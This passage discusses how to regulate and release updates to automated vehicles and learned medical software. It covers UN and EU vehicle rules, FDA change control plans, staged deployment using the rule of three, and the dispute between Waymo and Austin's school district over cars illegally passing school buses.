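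The argument for φ needs evidence other than the miles driven with the old software. Engineers can replay recorded encounters with the new software, or run paired tests on a track and in a simulator. They should do this separately for each important scenario, because a release that is safer on average may still be worse around school buses. Engineers can detect that through replay only if the recorded encounters include stopped buses.

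### Rules for systems that change

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so the regulator mostly acts afterwards, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. Companies must report crashes of their automated vehicles but not the miles they drive, so IIHS considers the current system inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion. Crash reports also omit violations that don't cause a crash, such as illegally passing a bus.

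In countries that apply United Nations vehicle rules, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to assess whether a software update affects any system covered by that approval, and to record the result. If the update does, they may need to have the approval extended. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, also requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service and report safety problems to the authorities.

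Rules for medical devices deal more directly with learned software. Since a 2022 change in the law, the FDA can approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. It can then make those changes without a new application. For a sepsis model, the plan might allow retraining on recent patients if the new version passes a test on fresh records. The plan could not change the model's intended use. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect data on a device's performance and safety actively and systematically throughout its lifetime.

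A change plan makes updates predictable, but it covers only tests somebody thought of in advance. Waymo tested its school-bus correction before installing it, and the cars still passed buses afterwards.

### Releasing in stages

If only real operation can reveal some failures, it is sensible to begin with few cars in easy conditions and expand as evidence accumulates. The operator can use the rule of three to decide how fast to expand. After n miles without a serious injury, the rate of serious injuries per mile is below 3/n with 95% confidence, so the next m miles should cause at most 3m/n serious injuries on average. That limit is three if the operator doubles the total distance, and one if it adds only a third. Salako and Muhammad describe a more refined version by Bishop and colleagues, called confidence bootstrapping, in which each stage of safe driving supports a prediction about a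 limited period ahead. Kalra and Paddock similarly want regulations that can evolve with the technology.

Staged deployment limits the harm from failures that show up early. It helps less with a fault that arrives in a later update, when the fleet is large, unless the operator also releases each update in stages. Waymo spread its school-bus correction over 12 days. According to reports carried by Claims Journal, the company plans to increase its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars. At that size, a fault that now causes one incident a week would cause about five.

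Critics object that staged release is an experiment on people who never agreed to take part. Unlike a passenger, a child who gets off a bus and crosses in front of a driverless taxi has not chosen to be exposed to it. According to Government Technology, Austin's school district wrote that "we cannot allow Waymo to continue endangering our students" while the company attempted a fix.

Supporters can reply that human drivers endanger those children too. In the January case, five other vehicles passed the same bus. If Waymo's figures are right, its cars have prevented about 840 injury crashes, which would have happened if the cars had been kept off the road until someone had proved them safe. Waymo (2026) also says that its system undergoes a formal safety review before it drives on public roads.

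This is a good argument against banning the cars, but the school district asked for much less. According to Axios, it wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure that its cars obeyed the law. Such a pause would have given up little of the safety benefit and removed most of the danger to the students. An operator and a city can agree on such conditions before the first car arrives. For instance, they could agree that after a second illegal pass of a school bus, the fleet stays away from schools at those hours until an outside reviewer has checked the correction.
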